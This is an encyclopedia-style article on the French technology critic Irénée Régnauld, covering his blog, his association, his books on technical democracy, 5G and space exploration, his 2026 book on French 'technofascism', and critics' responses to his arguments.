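# Irénée Régnauld: the career, books and activism of a French critic of technology

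## From the digital sector to sociology: his career, blog and research

Irénée Régnauld is a French essayist, blogger and sociologist who writes about the politics of technology. He argues that citizens, workers and public bodies should take part in deciding which technologies a society designs, adopts or gives up. French writers call this idea *démocratie technique*, or technical democracy. It contradicts the common view that technical progress will happen however people vote, and that society can only adapt.

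Régnauld has run the blog *Mais où va le web ?* ("Where is the web going?") since 2014, and he co-founded the association Le Mouton Numérique ("The Digital Sheep") in 2017. He wrote his first book with Yaël Benayoun in 2020 and a history of space exploration with the sociologist Arnaud Saint-Martin in 2024. *La sommation technologique*, published on 11 September 2026, is his first book as sole author. He is also a doctoral student at both the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school of social science in Paris, and INSA Rennes, an engineering school. Most of the dates here come from the author's note on La fabrique's page for *La sommation technologique*. Neither La fabrique nor his author page on Cairn.info, a French portal for academic journals, covers his earlier degrees, his jobs in the digital sector or how he came to criticise it.

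Journalists now tend to introduce him as a sociologist. Saliou (2026) did so in *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, on a podcast of the news site Next, while Lefèvre (2026) called him an "essayist and sociologist" in *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, for the weekly *Politis*. Lefèvre's label is closer to how he describes himself. In the introduction to *La sommation technologique*, Régnauld (2026) places himself as a researcher but says that he writes more as an essayist in this book. He adds that it would be too comfortable to pretend to observe from above a field he belongs to.

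### What technocritique means

That field is *technocritique*, the French current of thought and activism that treats technologies as political choices open to challenge, rather than as neutral tools or inevitable progress. It starts from the idea that a machine or computer system changes relations between people, such as an employer and a worker, or the police and a passer-by. If so, choosing the system is a political act, and the people who will live with it should be heard.

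Régnauld traces the quarrel back at least to the workers' struggles of early industrialisation. His French example is nuclear power. In the 1970s its opponents attacked "electro-fascism" and the "nucleocrats", long before anyone spoke of technofascism, a disputed term for the alliance of authoritarian politics with the technology industry. In 1976 activists set up an improvised camp at Mépieu, in the Isère, near the site of the future Superphénix reactor. Among other things, they wanted a real democratic debate on the project, which is more or less what Régnauld now demands for digital systems. Several hundred riot police moved against them, and four injured people went to hospital.

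Critics of technology object to it on different grounds. Régnauld borrows a distinction that the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury drew in 2016 between functionalist critique, which holds that a system does not work, and normative critique, which holds that it undermines justice, autonomy or a decent life. Someone who complains that police facial recognition picks out the wrong people is making a functionalist critique, which a more accurate algorithm would answer. Someone who does not want the police scanning faces in the street at all is making a normative critique, and would consider a more accurate algorithm worse.

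Another left-wing tradition took the opposite position. In a manifesto published in French in 2014, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called on the left to seize the technical power of capitalism and redirect it, seeing no point in slowing it down. Régnauld thinks this "accelerationism" never had enough popular support to succeed, and that the far right has since taken over the term.

Régnauld, himself part of the current, estimates that technocritique is a minority position but has political influence on the left, because it supplies ideas, forms of action and directions for activists. Others within the current disagree about what it is. The ecological review *Terrestres* published a critical reading of his 2026 book under the title *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* ("What is technocritique?") (Allier and Lapière-Bourrély, 2026). The review's site has a standing heading for technocritique,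 alongside climate, feminism and degrowth.

### *Mais où va le web ?*

Régnauld describes his blog as a contribution to debates on new technologies, especially digital ones. He edits and publishes it himself. He posts irregularly, with six posts in May 2025, four in June, and none in August or October.

Many of the posts are book reviews, and not only of books by fellow critics of technology. In November 2023 Régnauld reviewed *The Coming Wave*, in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, says that artificial intelligence must be "contained". The following March he wrote about a book by Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, which he found a little technical but fascinating. In May he wrote about *Les Santiago Boys*, on utopian engineers who stood up to big technology companies and spy agencies. A year later he discussed the historian Sylvie Laurent's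 work on the "Californian counter-revolution" and Sébastien Broca's on the shift from internet utopia to digital capitalism.

In other posts he shares research that few of his readers would otherwise see, such as an article from the journal *AI & Ethics* or a report on the climate effects of space activity, which he considered a rare find. He also comments on the news. In February 2024 he wrote about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, on which negotiators had reached a political agreement the previous December. A post from April 2024 begins with a quotation about how hard it is to talk things over with "the machine" over a coffee in the hope of getting one's work schedule changed. The remaining posts are notices of his own talks, interviews and op-eds.

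The subjects of his blog posts follow his books fairly closely. Six of the fifteen posts Régnauld published between November 2023 and May 2024 concern space, and the history he wrote with Saint-Martin came out during that period, on 2 February 2024. He went back to Starfish Prime, the American nuclear test in space of July 1962, and to the ethics of space exploration, a field of debate since the 1980s. In one post from January 2024, he starts from the position that Europe should work out an original vision of space exploration instead of taking the American one as its model.

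By 2025 the blog's focus had shifted from space to AI and the political right. That September Régnauld reviewed *Apocalypse Nerds*, by Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, and praised it as a meticulous portrait. He then cited it in the introduction to his 2026 book as his reference for the word "technofascism". Two weeks after the review he wrote a post that begins with the old slogan "Nuclear power? No thanks!", and the same introduction also mentions the anti-nuclear movement. He seems to use the blog partly as a reading notebook, where he tries out material before putting it in a book.

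### Promises of artificial general intelligence, June 2025

On 11 June 2025 Régnauld wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He remarked wearily that predictions of its arrival had become a habit: AGI is coming tomorrow, or rather in six months, if one believes a certain chief executive.

He kept complaining about this repetition for the rest of the month. On 20 June he observed that one innovation drives out another, and that blockchain's promises of social emancipation had hardly faded before the next promise arrived. On 26 June he presented a paper, which he called original, on the use of history in the making of technological futures. The paper follows a series of reports over time, an approach concerned less with whether the latest forecast is true than with what became of earlier ones.

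The six months ran out in December 2025. In November 2026 Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, was still speaking of AGI as a future event, and gave even a "minimal" version a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Régnauld was right to doubt the deadline, but missing it did not mean that the technology was stalling. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everybody had expected too little. Company leaders, whom Régnauld was teasing, had been only slightly too optimistic.

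Régnauld did not make that mistake, or at least not for long. In the 2026 introduction, he writes that nobody can go on pretending not to see the social power of language models, or dismiss them as a passing fashion. He points out that the French are among the most active users of generative AI in the world, and he expects people's reliance on these systems to continue even if a financial bubble bursts.

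### The critique of Asma Mhalla, May 2024

On 17 May 2024 Régnauld published a critique of Asma Mhalla's book *Technopolitique*, subtitled "how technology makes soldiers of us". Mhalla is a political scientist and a prominent voice on the subject. She does research at a political anthropology laboratory attached to EHESS, the school where Régnauld is a doctoral student, and teaches at Sciences Po and the École polytechnique.

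*Technopolitique* (Mhalla, 2024) is mainly about the technology giants and the state. Mhalla studies how these companies have reshaped states, above all the United States, and how they have made themselves necessary to its strategic competition with China. She also examines the damage to democracy when new technologies help extreme ideas spread.

Régnauld shares the worry about American technology companies but differs on where to look. In the 2026 introduction, he warns that focusing on Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel has the perverse effect of letting the French believe that the problem comes from elsewhere. He also thinks that the drama of rival powers hides how far they agree, because all of them want to digitise everything, whatever the consequences. He does not name Mhalla there, but an analysis built around competition between the United States and China is open to both objections.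 Mhalla's next book, *Cyberpunk*, subtitled "the new totalitarian system", appeared in September 2025. According to Pirić's review of the same title (2025), she again concentrates on the United States and the English-speaking digital world.

### Research on the people who build the systems

Régnauld's academic work, unlike his reviews, starts from the people employed in the digital industry. Cairn.info gives his affiliation as the EPIN team of the COSTECH laboratory at the université de technologie de Compiègne (UTC), north of Paris, and lists seven articles under his name. The most recent and most read is "Critique of the digital industry by 'workers from the middle'", which he wrote with Clément Mabi for the journal *Réseaux* in 2022.

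The article is a study of Onestla.tech, a community of French digital workers who earn their living from what they criticise. The phrase "from the middle" refers to their intermediate position in the industry. Mabi and Régnauld examine the community's collective identity and what they call project-based mobilisation, in which people organise around particular projects. Mabi had long been familiar with related questions. In *Mettre les technologies à « leur juste place » ?*, Mabi (2024) looks back critically on ten years of work on citizen participation in digital settings.

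His doctorate apparently concerns the same kind of people. La fabrique names the two institutions but not the subject. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, describes Régnauld as a researcher who now observes how software developers relate to AI, which is presumably his thesis topic. When Régnauld lists the professions most active against AI at work, he names translators, designers and teachers, who fear that it will replace them or make their work worse. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include developers, although language models can also write software.

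### Talks and press

Régnauld also discusses these subjects with a general audience. He was the guest on "Aux armes, citoyens numériques !" ("To arms, digital citizens!"), an episode of Trench Tech, a French talk show on technology and ethics. The title plays on the refrain of the *Marseillaise*. In a column for the same episode, the contributor Holubowicz asked whether people must adopt every new technology just because nobody can stop progress.

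In spring 2025 Régnauld spoke in Rennes at the invitation of Designers Éthiques, an association concerned with the ethics of digital design. Jacques-François Marchandise, formerly of the digital think tank Fing, also spoke at the event.

That November he appeared in two national publications. On the 15th he announced an interview with Mélinée Le Priol of the Catholic daily *La Croix*, under a headline that begins with the claim that artificial intelligence is a political question, which is the basic claim of technocritique applied to AI. On the 18th the magazine *Le Nouvel Obs* published an op-ed he had written with Saint-Martin, the sociologist and co-author of the space book, who by then was also a member of the National Assembly.

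## Le Mouton Numérique and the two co-written books

Régnauld writes his blog alone, but he has done much of his other work with other people. He co-founded Le Mouton Numérique in 2017. Its first brochure promised debates between *penseurs* (thinkers) and *faiseurs* (makers), roughly the people who study digital technology and the people who build it. Régnauld could have taken part as either. The author's note in *Una historia de la conquista espacial* (2026), the Spanish edition of his space history, describes him as a consultant, an essayist and an associate researcher at Compiègne.

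On 28 January 2020 the association hosted a lecture by Rémi Durand, a sociologist of science and technology. Régnauld wrote about it on his own blog five weeks later. The rest of his work is also his own rather than the association's. He and Yaël Benayoun signed their 2020 book in their own names, not on behalf of the members, though journalists who interview him usually mention that he co-founded the association.

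The economics magazine Alternatives Économiques (2020) presented Le Mouton Numérique as an association that draws attention to the social, political and environmental stakes of digital technology. Six years later, Lefèvre called it "technocritique". Its members may have gone from hosting a forum where thinkers meet makers to taking a side in the debate, but two journalists' labels are weak evidence for that.

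### *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* (2020)

The title of Régnauld's book with Benayoun means "Technologies everywhere, democracy nowhere", and the subtitle is a plea for technological choices to become everybody's business. In the months before it came out, Régnauld blogged about calls for a moratorium on facial recognition, the fashion for "ethical" technology, and software that sets employees' working hours. In February 2020 he complained that people were considering these controversies one at a time and so missing what was at stake in them as a whole; the book considers them together.

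Its argument starts from the idea that groups with different political views struggle over how to define a technology and whether to deploy it. As Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques, technologies don't arrive by themselves under some law of evolution. Once the winners deploy a technology, it confirms and even extends their view of how people should live, because everyone else has to organise their lives around it. The question is then why voters almost never get to make such decisions.

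Régnauld and Benayoun's first answer is that promoters of new technology deny that there is anything to decide. They say that you can't stop progress, or that France is falling behind and must catch up. Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2020), a French network engineer who reviewed the book on his website that September, found this part the easiest and agreed with it most. He called such talk anti-political as well as anti-democratic, because it excludes the choice from discussion. He also noticed that the two slogans conflict, since if a country can fall behind, progress can apparently be stopped.

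The second answer is that when criticism does get through, companies and governments tend to respond by offering ethics: charters, seminars, a promise of "ethical tech". Régnauld and Benayoun use the example of advertising screens that collect personal data from people walking past. People debated whether this surveillance was ethical and whether it complied with data protection law. Meanwhile, hardly anyone had to defend the screens themselves, which use electricity and grab the attention of passers-by who never asked for them. An operator could satisfy the ethicists by switching off the data collection, and still keep every screen. An objection to one feature is much easier to satisfy than an objection to the whole technology, a difference similar to the one between functionalist and normative critique.

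Bortzmeyer accepted this too, but used it to criticise Régnauld and Benayoun. Another of their examples is the self-driving car that must choose, just before a crash, whose life to endanger. He considers this a philosopher's distraction from the real questions about cars, since drivers and machines will rarely face such a clear dilemma. He thought Régnauld and Benayoun had been distracted by it themselves, because they gave it so much space.

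The last part, which Bortzmeyer thought both the most interesting and the trickiest, proposes remedies. Régnauld and Benayoun think citizens first need to recover some confidence that they can change things. Citizens should then examine technologies one by one, accepting some, hesitating over others and refusing the rest. A central test is whether a technology would favour authoritarian tendencies or democracy. Their model is the citizens' conference, in which a group, sometimes drawn by lot, studies a subject before giving an opinion, but they want to make such an assembly permanent and give it real powers. They finish with five accounts of citizens who have deliberated on technical subjects. Bortzmeyer found these interesting and took them as evidence that nobody has settled the future in advance.

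### The case of 5G

The book appeared during a French dispute over 5G, which Régnauld and Benayoun discuss at length. By Régnauld's account, planners expected mobile data use to keep rising and concluded that the country needed a bigger network. He calls such forecasts close to self-fulfilling prophecies, presumably because a bigger network encourages people to use more data. He says the state then imposed the choice without consulting local elected officials or residents, and put the means before the ends because nobody asked what people wanted the network for.

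One group of citizens, the Citizens' Convention on Climate, did get to consider 5G. The government had convened its 150 members, drawn by lot, to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. In June 2020, 98% of them backed a moratorium on 5G, according to *La 5G coûte que coûte, au mépris de la démocratie ?*, a written parliamentary question by the left-wing deputy François Ruffin. They saw no real use in moving up from 4G.

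President Emmanuel Macron had said he would take up all but three of the Convention's proposals. The moratorium was not one of the exceptions, but the government went ahead with 5G anyway. When the newly elected mayors of several large cities also asked for a moratorium, Macron replied that he did not believe in the "Amish model" as an answer to ecological problems, and suggested that opponents wanted to go back to the oil lamp.

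Régnauld thought this destructive because the executive had swept aside citizens' democratic work, giving anyone invited to the next convention reason to doubt its purpose. He also predicted that the president's contempt would lead only to more burned antennas. In *Déploiement de la 5G*, an op-ed for *Le Monde*, the computer scientist Marceau Coupechoux (2020) recalled that people in the United Kingdom had damaged or set fire to phone masts in April, some of them believing that 5G waves spread Covid-19. Coupechoux had no sympathy for the theory, but he concluded that France needed to regain democratic control of technologies it had left to the market and to geopolitical rivalry.

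Most people at the end of this chain have no say in it. Some already struggle to reach public services that have gone entirely online, and Régnauld says 5G represents the fully digital society they are being moved into. France also has to divide its carbon dioxide emissions by six by 2050, and he wanted the promoters to explain whether 5G would help. More efficient equipment doesn't guarantee lower emissions because of the rebound effect, in which people use a service more when it needs less energy, so total consumption can rise. He admitted that nobody knew how to calculate the overall contribution of digital technology, which also has good uses such as car-sharing. He concluded that the country should take time to debate before building.

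He did not want a referendum on 5G. He said a yes-or-no vote was poorly suited to a complicated subject, since 5G could be deployed in several ways, and that people were asking for one only because they had run out of options. France already has a public body, the Commission nationale du débat public, that brings experts, politicians, industrialists and citizens together for such discussions. He also rejected the argument that 5G would bring factories back to France. In his view, governments make that decision, and treating it as dependent on a phone network is technological determinism.

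Bortzmeyer was unconvinced by the chapter. He agreed that Régnauld and Benayoun were right to dismiss the health scare, but said that they did not seriously discuss the other arguments. He also doubted the premise, shared by both camps, that 5G was a major question for the whole of society. His complaint is fair, because an assembly could not debate every upgrade, and Régnauld and Benayoun need some way to tell which ones change the direction of a technology and which only make it faster. Régnauld himself describes the move from 4G to 5G as an improvement of what already exists.

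### Can the public decide technical matters?

The usual objection to this is that most people don't know enough. Bortzmeyer rejects the claim that the public is too stupid to be trusted with technical choices, but he objects that someone who has spent weeks studying a subject has the same vote in an election as someone who hasn't watched a single video about it. He thinks this does real damage on technical questions. He mentions an opinion poll that asked the French whether chloroquine worked against Covid-19, which he found absurd, less because the respondents weren't doctors than because nobody knew how much effort any of them had made to find out. He thinks people don't have to be professionals to decide, but they do have to learn something first, which he says politicians also fail to do. He found this requirement missing from the book.

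Bortzmeyer grants that people drawn by lot for a citizens' conference have the time and the means to learn, which gives Régnauld and Benayoun part of a reply. Régnauld says such formats also curb conspiracy theories and raise the level of debate. So what matters is how competent people are after deliberating, which a poll can't measure.

The philosopher Adeline Barbin gives a different defence of technical democracy in *La démocratie des techniques* (2024), which Stanislas Deprez reviewed in *To your machines, citizens!* She criticises the division of labour behind the objection, in which experts supply neutral facts and the public reacts to them. For example, the European Union makes food companies label genetically modified ingredients so that shoppers can choose, but shoppers never get to discuss whether growing such crops was wise. Barbin wants citizens to help decide which goals research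 should pursue, which topics it should address and which methods it may use, but not to vote on scientific results. Politics already steers scientists' work, including through grants, and a minority of scientists currently sets the priorities for questions that concern everybody.

This answer works well for the 150 members of the Convention, but less well for the millions of people who have not heard the experts and may see no reason to accept the verdict of strangers picked by lot. The Convention is also an awkward example, even for its admirers, because its members had to work on the climate and 5G was a side issue. But the 5G affair suggests that a lack of competence did not block the decision, since the citizens had studied, deliberated and reached near-unanimity, and the government ignored them. Deprez, who finds Barbin persuasive, also doubts whether politicians, scientists and companies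 would listen. This is presumably why Régnauld and Benayoun insist on "real powers".

Bortzmeyer's other, more serious objection is that Régnauld and Benayoun want citizens to judge in advance whether a technology will favour democracy, when technologies surprise even their inventors. People debating the internet before it spread would hardly have predicted its effects, and nothing in the network of the 1980s made today's Facebook inevitable. Barbin wants citizens involved as early as possible, which is also when anyone knows least about the effects. A permanent assembly would at least have an advantage over a single convention, since it could revisit a decision once the effects were visible.

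Bortzmeyer also thought the authors sometimes wrote as if technology had consequences by itself, when people had decided, for example, to dismantle railway lines in favour of cars. Régnauld himself holds that people make these choices, so the criticism is of lapses and not of the argument. Bortzmeyer's other objection was that they grouped very different movements together as "anti-tech": Amazon warehouse workers, Uber drivers who want recognition as employees, and opponents of Linky, the French smart electricity meter. Amazon's workers are fighting exploitation, he said, and it doesn't matter that their employer counts as a technology company. That is true of low pay, but less obviously true where software sets people's hours, as in the systems Régnauld had blogged about that January, because a dispute over working conditions there is partly a dispute over the software.

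### *Une histoire de la conquête spatiale* (2024)

Régnauld wrote his next book about a different industry and with a new co-author, Saint-Martin. Saint-Martin came to the book from the CNRS, the French national research centre, and sits in the National Assembly for the left-wing party La France insoumise. *Une histoire de la conquête spatiale* (2024) follows space programmes from Nazi rockets to "New Space", the wave of private companies led by SpaceX.

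Régnauld and Saint-Martin begin at Cape Canaveral on 16 November 2022, when NASA launched its 98-metre SLS rocket in front of at least 100,000 people. The only passenger in the capsule was a dummy full of sensors. The launch was part of Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, which was estimated to cost 93 billion dollars from 2012 to 2025. It looked like a repeat of Apollo, except that China had replaced the Soviet Union as the rival, private companies shared the glory and the plan was to stay on the Moon. Régnauld and Saint-Martin think these differences are smaller than they look. They argue that one model, "conquest", took shape among scattered groups of engineers in the 1930s, became established in wartime military research and grew into a large-scale organisation during the Cold War. In their view, later periods added new uses without changing its course.

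The first chapter is about Peenemünde, where engineers of the Third Reich developed the V-2 rocket. The factory that mass-produced it, Mittelwerk, was attached to the Dora-Nordhausen complex of concentration camps. After the war the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all drew on Peenemünde's way of organising rocket research, and many of the engineers resettled in Alabama to work for the Americans. Specialists know this history well, but Régnauld and Saint-Martin put it first because they see it as the origin of the technology and its organisation, and think general histories treat it as an embarrassing accident.

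In the second chapter, they ask how the public came to want all this. They argue that people had to be won over before space could be conquered, and they describe how science fiction, Disney productions, artists' impressions and celebrity astronauts did it. They call this "astroculture". The third chapter covers what the spectacle helped to hide: high-altitude nuclear explosions, anti-satellite missiles, spy satellites and, from 2019, the US Space Force. A rocket and a ballistic missile are nearly the same machine, and while crowds watched the Moon launches, far more rockets stood ready on Earth with nuclear warheads.

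The fourth chapter covers business in space, or "astrocapitalism". Telecommunications make up most of the real market, while asteroid mining and a Martian economy remain promises. Private enterprise in space dates back to the 1960s, earlier than its admirers suppose, and states have guided it throughout. Saint-Martin probably contributed most to this chapter, since he had already published research on space venture capital and on attempts to appropriate the Moon. The last chapter explores other ways of using space, including robotic exploration, climate observation and astronomy, a way to contemplate the sky without exploiting it.

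The book draws mostly on other historians' work, along with biographies and histories of particular programmes, some of which were secret until fairly recently. Notes fill 46 of the 276 pages in the French edition. Régnauld and Saint-Martin acknowledge that they concentrate on the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, and say less about France and China. A reader might object that a technology's origins don't determine its purpose, and that satellites which monitor the climate don't fit the conquest story well. Régnauld and Saint-Martin concede that such satellites are essential, but answer that conquest now endangers them, because thousands of satellites and growing debris could make low orbit hard to use.

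The democratic argument carries over fairly directly from the 2020 book. Enthusiasts present expansion into space as humanity's destiny, governments accept it as inevitable and desirable, and anyone who declines to join in is accused of going against history, as in the Amish remark but on a larger scale. Public money funds much of the programme, and the debris and light pollution affect people who never chose it, including astronomers. Lefèvre reads the book as an earlier plea for democratic control of technological choices. But in their introduction Régnauld and Saint-Martin offer no equivalent of the assembly drawn by lot. They set out to show that expansion into space was a choice, and Régnauld returned to the question of institutions only in 2026, with proposals that involve trade unions, public services and local authorities.

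The book has found readers outside the French left. Fondo de Cultura Económica printed 3,000 copies of Víctor Goldstein's Spanish translation in Buenos Aires in March 2026, and the encyclopedia entry *Anthropologie du spatial* lists the French original among its references. Régnauld discussed the book on the podcast episode *New space old school*, whose host wanted to know who profits from the story of conquest and what the alternatives are. Saint-Martin wrote *Les astrocapitalistes* (2025), about the colonisation of Mars, asteroid mining and space tourism, on his own.

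## La sommation technologique (2026): its argument and its critics

The last part of *La sommation technologique* is about the institutions missing from the space history. In French, a *sommation* is a formal order to comply, such as the warning police give before using force on a crowd. Régnauld uses the word for the demand that society adapt to new technology or fall behind. The full title adds *au temps des catastrophes* ("in a time of catastrophes"). The 208-page book covers French "technofascism", then the failings he sees in technocritique, then what he would do instead.

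Régnauld opens the book at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In his paraphrase, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the assembled leaders that AI was an opportunity and that whatever slowed it down had to leave history, starting with Europe's digital regulations. The day before, Macron had announced 109 billion euros for new data centres in France, most of it private money. Régnauld interprets both announcements as the same order. The talk of France "falling behind" that he and Benayoun attacked in 2020 was a politer version of it. Régnauld writes that the call to adapt has now turned into a "brutal summons to follow or disappear", as quoted in AgoraVox's *La course à l'abîme* (2026).

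### French "technofascism"

Régnauld puts "technofascism" in quotation marks in his chapter title. He takes the word from *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), in which Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that the reactionaries and technology enthusiasts around Trump have few principles in common but share enemies, including democratic institutions and international law. Régnauld's epigraph quotes the historian Robert Paxton, who describes the older fascism in much the same way, as a two-part glue in which a shared hatred of liberalism holds fascist dynamism and conservative order together.

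Chatonsky, in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, criticizes the word "technofascism" for offering an almost journalistic reading of events. It names what anyone can see, billionaires supporting an authoritarian president, and he takes its popularity as a sign of how little it explains. Such support is less obvious in France, where Régnauld concedes that the tendency is not yet at full strength. He therefore has to identify the people who, he says, already promote it there, from the "extreme centre" to the far right.

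Guillaud, who reviewed the book four days after it came out, lists many of these commentators, including Laurent Alexandre, Olivier Babeau and Carlos Diaz. In a line Guillaud quotes, Régnauld describes this milieu as "self-proclaimed experts, brokers of the start-up world, researchers turned influencers". Guillaud says they keep repeating that regulation holds back innovation and that the public sector fails. Régnauld thinks they want to "change the climate of opinion" until people believe that they can only adapt.

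The book also covers financiers. Guillaud names Pierre-Édouard Stérin, Charles Beigbeder and Pierre Entremont, and says that such financiers invest to serve a political agenda as well as to make a profit. He reports that Entremont promised to give priority to entrepreneurs with an IQ above 130, and invested in Orasio, a company that aims to become the Palantir of intelligent video surveillance. Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. Régnauld had been following the French right for some time, and in July 2025 he wrote about one of its gatherings, the Sommet des Libertés, in *Mais où va le web ?*.

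A list like this can show that people with these views exist and have money, but not how much influence they have. Régnauld also says that the technology sector does not share a single ideology, and he criticizes entrepreneurs who disagree with these views for keeping quiet.

In the passage that Guillaud considers central, Régnauld also describes an "ordinary fascisation of the state" that comes from what France already had: a strong central state, an administration fond of keeping files, growing police powers, harsher immigration law and what he calls the hunt for the poor. In his account, technology companies found a customer that already wanted to watch and sort people. He cites a March 2026 investigation by the news site Disclose for the claim that French police illegally use facial recognition on their phones. He also counts 24 uses of the word "simplification" in a 2024 speech by Gabriel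 Attal, then prime minister, about bringing AI into the administration. He reads such speeches as preparation for privatising public services.

This is why he told Lefèvre that technology "is not intrinsically fascist", but that new technologies in France contribute to social sorting. If the state's own habits are the main cause, buying French software instead of American won't help much. Manuel Cervera-Marzal, who interviewed Régnauld for Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), even counts promoters of "digital sovereignty" as part of the reactionary bloc.

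A reader who commented under that interview disagreed, at least about nuclear power, arguing that the technology is fascist in itself because plants require secrecy, maximum security and a small circle of unsupervised experts. Régnauld's examples don't settle the question. The police kept files long before they had smartphones, which supports him. But an officer with a paper file couldn't identify a stranger in the street within seconds, and a government that inherits a tool that can do this is able to use it, however liberal its predecessor was. Régnauld argues more convincingly that the state was already becoming more repressive than that the tools have no tendency of their own.

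### The argument with his own camp

Régnauld calls his criticism of technocritique the more thankless part of the work. He wants to find the blind spots of the people he criticises before opponents exploit them. He says he doesn't want to discredit these people, who are often responding to the same rise of the far right that worries him.

Régnauld objects to left accelerationism for more than its lack of popular support. He also disputes the assumption in Srnicek and Williams's manifesto that capitalist technology would serve any owner equally well. He cites the political scientist Maxime Ouellet, who draws on Marx to argue that companies designed these systems for profit and for control over labour, so a new owner would have to redesign them. Software that times warehouse workers to the second, for example, would go on timing them under public ownership.

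Régnauld also points out that the manifesto cites Nick Land, a British essayist whose positions he calls openly anti-egalitarian and who he thinks helps spread technofascist ideas. *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (Durand Folco, 2026) likewise places a "neoreactionary" accelerationism among the roots of technofascism. But Régnauld thinks the manifesto raised an uncomfortable question when it asked whether the left could still be satisfied with small, temporary spaces outside capitalism. He grants that direct action sometimes wins but doubts that it can win often enough without institutions.

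Critics at the other extreme want to break with industrial modernity. Régnauld objects that total refusal is often powerless. People may need some of these technologies in everyday life, so a left that wants to withdraw from them has to make the withdrawal acceptable. He also argues that nostalgia can leave an opening for the right. In Hors Série, Cervera-Marzal writes more bluntly of a "reactionary ecology" that attacks women and queer people as accomplices of technology. The accusation presumably concerns contraception, assisted reproduction and gender transition, all of which depend on modern medicine.

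Technocritics had been arguing about this before Régnauld's book. In Terrestres' *Casser leurs machines* (2025), the organisers of an annual weekend of talks and screenings said that people often present feminism and the critique of technology as incompatible, and that they wanted to state publicly that they belonged to both movements. Some of them refuse smartphones and oppose nuclear power, so one can reject much of modern technology without defending a natural order. Régnauld's charge therefore applies to some technocritics at most.

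Others reject the charge altogether. Régnauld may or may not have the Grenoble anti-industrial group Pièces et main d'œuvre in mind, but its polemic *Lille et les techies néo-bolcheviques* gives an idea of how such critics answer. It calls the accusation a slander that left-wing lovers of technology have recycled for decades, and replies that the far right has always cared more for technology than for ecology. The first part of Régnauld's own book tends to support that reply, but this doesn't clear the ecologists, because there can be reactionaries on both sides. The quarrel has some history, and the polemic also attacks Onestla.tech, the community of digital workers that Régnauld studied with Mabi, as "alter-machinists" who aspire to tyranny.

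Régnauld also criticises people who treat a halt or a moratorium as the only solution to AI and leave alone the capitalist order that "programmes and finances" it. The reasoning seems to be that a pause stops one product for a time, but the investors, the employers who want cheaper labour and the governments that want surveillance remain, and will revive it when the pause ends or turn to something else. He doesn't oppose moratoriums as such, since he defended the citizens who asked for one on 5G.

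Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that people who disagree about capitalism can still agree on a pause, and that anyone who expects serious harm from AI within a few years can't wait for a different economic system. Régnauld's objection works against a moratorium with no further plan, but less well against one meant as a first step.

He is also impatient with critics who say that AI doesn't work. Part of this functionalist critique, he writes, is "already out of play" because people rely so heavily on these systems. At work, language models already shift tasks between people, speed up the pace and change who has power over whom. He cites Henrik Skaug Sætra, who argues that calling the models "stochastic parrots", machines that recombine language without understanding it, has kept critics from seeing their social effects and delayed a political response.

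Heavy use doesn't prove that a system works. An unreliable program that decides welfare claims does more damage as more offices adopt it, and showing its errors may be the quickest way to get rid of it. Régnauld dismisses only part of the functionalist critique, which leaves room for such cases. But he is right about the larger strategy. Critics who argue only that AI fails have a weaker case each time it improves, and no argument against a system that does exactly what an employer wants.

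### What he proposes

The programme follows from a "guiding hypothesis" that the future depends on democratic control over how people design technology. Régnauld also requires that society reduce what it needs to and give the rest social purposes that it has openly debated. He then asks which institutions, checks on power and forms of ownership could achieve this.

In workplaces, he looks to trade unions. He welcomes the existing protests against AI but wants workers to have lasting means of influence, not only the chance to react. Public services and local authorities would prepare public discussion of uses and needs, so that people ask what a system is for before anyone buys it. He thought this step was missing with 5G. He also proposes a right not to digitise and the deliberate removal of digital systems from certain activities (*dénumérisation*). A town hall could, for example, reopen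 a counter in place of an online form. He wants to socialise data centres, networks and similar infrastructure, placing them under democratic control rather than leaving them to the market or an authoritarian state.

Most of these bodies already exist, whereas the 2020 proposal centred on a new permanent assembly. The change helps with one weakness of the earlier plan, that people may not accept the verdict of strangers drawn by lot. Union members and voters have at least chosen their representatives. But unions and councils have interests of their own. A builders' union may want the data centre that a teachers' union opposes, and a mayor may want the tax revenue.

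In the introduction Régnauld doesn't say who would decide in such a case, or whether a union could veto a system or only demand to discuss it. Nor does he say who would hold the "right not to digitise". It could protect a citizen who wants to deal with a human being, an employee who refuses a tool, or a town that declines a national platform, and these claims could easily conflict. After summarising the book, Cervera-Marzal still poses the strategic questions of whether to de-digitise society, which technologies to abandon, slow down, transform or keep, and how to socialise the infrastructure. Régnauld warns that his answers will be imperfect and tentative.

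### Data centres as a test

Data centres are a good test of the programme because they need permits, land and a great deal of electricity. Régnauld cites projections of European demand from an October 2025 report by the Shift Project, a French think tank that works on decarbonising the economy.

| Year | Electricity demand of data centres in Europe |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 97 TWh |
| 2030 | 165 to 200 TWh |
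| 2035 | 290 to 369 TWh |

By 2035 data centres' demand for electricity would be three to nearly four times its 2023 level, and their share of all electricity consumption could rise from about 2.5% to almost 7.5%. Régnauld calls the increase colossal and incompatible with climate targets. It is certainly large, but whether it is incompatible with those targets depends on how Europe generates the power and on what else needs it, since electricity used by servers can't also replace petrol in cars or gas in boilers. These figures are forecasts, and in 2020 Régnauld called the forecasts for mobile data close to self-fulfilling prophecies. The same caution applies here, but it suits his argument, because if demand in 2035 depends on what governments and companies decide to build, people can still decide against it.

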